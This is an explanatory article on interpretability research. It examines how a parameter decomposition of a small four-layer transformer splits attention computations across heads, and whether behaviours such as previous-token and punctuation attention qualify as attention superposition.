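where g is the estimated importance and r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength. The adversary that tests the pieces chooses some values of r, and others are random. A further penalty discourages pieces that are needed too often.

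The researchers' four-layer model has six heads per layer. They allotted 38,912 pieces to its 24 weight matrices, and about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 were necessary at each position. In layer 1, the query matrix used only 15 pieces and the key matrix 48. Each matrix contains the weights for all six heads, so one piece can affect several of them.

### Recent words, punctuation and "there is"

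Head 1 of layer 1 is a standard previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the token before. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, which are necessary at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. The interaction between them is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. It is clearest in head 1 but also appears in other heads of the layer.

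Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them. Removing any other query piece made almost no difference. This is good causal evidence that several heads depend on the same piece.

These heads don't seem to copy the same information, however. The parts of the residual stream they read through their OV circuits overlapped no more than expected by chance, with one exception, and they wrote to largely different parts too. The researchers cautiously suggest that the heads attend to the same recent words to collect more information than one head could hold.

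The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". This second interaction is strongest for tokens further back in the text. Head 4 can attend to such boundaries many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 only a few tokens back, and head 2 responds weakly to very recent ones. Information about where the last boundary was could help the model close a bracket or continue a list. The evidence comes from the weights and example prompts, and doesn't include an ablation like the one for recent words.

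The third behaviour is the match between the query piece for linking verbs and the key pieces for "it" and "there". It helps detect the "there" of "there is a problem", which asserts that something exists, and the "it" of "it is unusual", which refers to nothing in particular. This behaviour is much less spread out, since the query piece has most of its weight in head 3, some in head 5 and almost none elsewhere. The two key pieces tend to be active with the same value pieces, although at least one value piece is active only with the key piece for "there".

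### Does this count as superposition?

In May 2026, a month after the report by Bushnaq and colleagues, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. By their strict criterion, a behaviour must be hard to interpret in any single head and become clear only when several heads are examined together. The heads that count characters and break lines in Claude 3.5 Haiku don't qualify, because each of them makes sense alone.

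An attention version of the "Hebrew feature", which researchers found in an MLP, would also be an acceptable example. Each of many heads would seem to have a clear purpose when strongly active, but their weaker activity would together contain another behaviour.

| Behaviour in the 67-million-parameter model | Heads involved | Can a researcher find it in one head? |
|---|---|---|
| Attending to recent words | Most of the layer | Yes, head 1 shows it clearly |
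| Attending to punctuation | Most of the layer, at different distances | Probably, in head 4 |
| Detecting "it is" and "there is" | Mainly head 3, then head 5 | Probably, in head 3 |

The first behaviour doesn't meet this standard, and the other two probably don't either. This doesn't contradict Bushnaq and colleagues, who say that attention layers distribute computations over heads but reserve "superposition" for cases with more computations than heads. They add that such cases may not be the general rule.

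This distinction also helps reconcile two statements from Anthropic. In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues reported significant evidence of attention superposition. A year later, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, said they had no confirmed example. The earlier evidence came from averages over thousands of features. Such averages can show that descriptions become shorter when features may use several heads, but they don't identify a behaviour that disappears when someone looks at each head separately.

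### Could the method create the spreading?

Parameter decomposition may also make behaviours look more distributed than they are. Suppose two heads read the same direction v from the stream and turn it into different query vectors, a and b. The researchers' query matrix stacks the two heads' weights:

[a vᵀ; b vᵀ] = [a; b] vᵀ

The right-hand side is a single rank-one piece, so the method can describe both heads with one piece whether or not they use the information for the same purpose. Training encourages this because it rewards short descriptions.

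Training does favour separate pieces when the two heads need the direction on different texts, because each piece would then be necessary less often. But this pressure is weak for the query piece behind the first two behaviours, which is necessary at nearly every token. If a direction is always present, many heads might also read it for unrelated reasons. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a piece with weight in several heads is only weak evidence of a distributed computation. They also saw signs that some pieces combined two unrelated computations, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs.

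The ablation is harder to dismiss, because it reduced attention to recent words in several heads. It shows that these heads share an input, but separate computations can use the same input. The researchers could remove the piece from one head at a time and measure the effect on later layers. They could also repeat the decomposition with every piece confined to one head, as Jermyn and colleagues did with their transcoder. If this version needed only a few more pieces, most of the spreading would be an artifact of the decomposition.

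The decomposition also has errors that make fine distinctions risky. When the researchers weakened supposedly unnecessary pieces at random, the loss rose from the original model's 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after only about 27% of its training. A sufficiently persistent adversary could destroy the predictions by changing only pieces that the method had judged unnecessary. Some of those pieces must therefore matter in combination, and such an error could hide a behaviour that is spread thinly over many heads.

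Attention to punctuation is the most promising place to look for a real example. Head 1 attends to punctuation, but much more strongly to the previous token, as in the second kind of case that Luger and colleagues describe. Researchers could remove the punctuation interaction from head 4, where it is easiest to see, and check whether the model can still close brackets. If the model failed only after they removed the interaction from the other heads as well, those heads would together be doing something that isn't visible in their main attention patterns.
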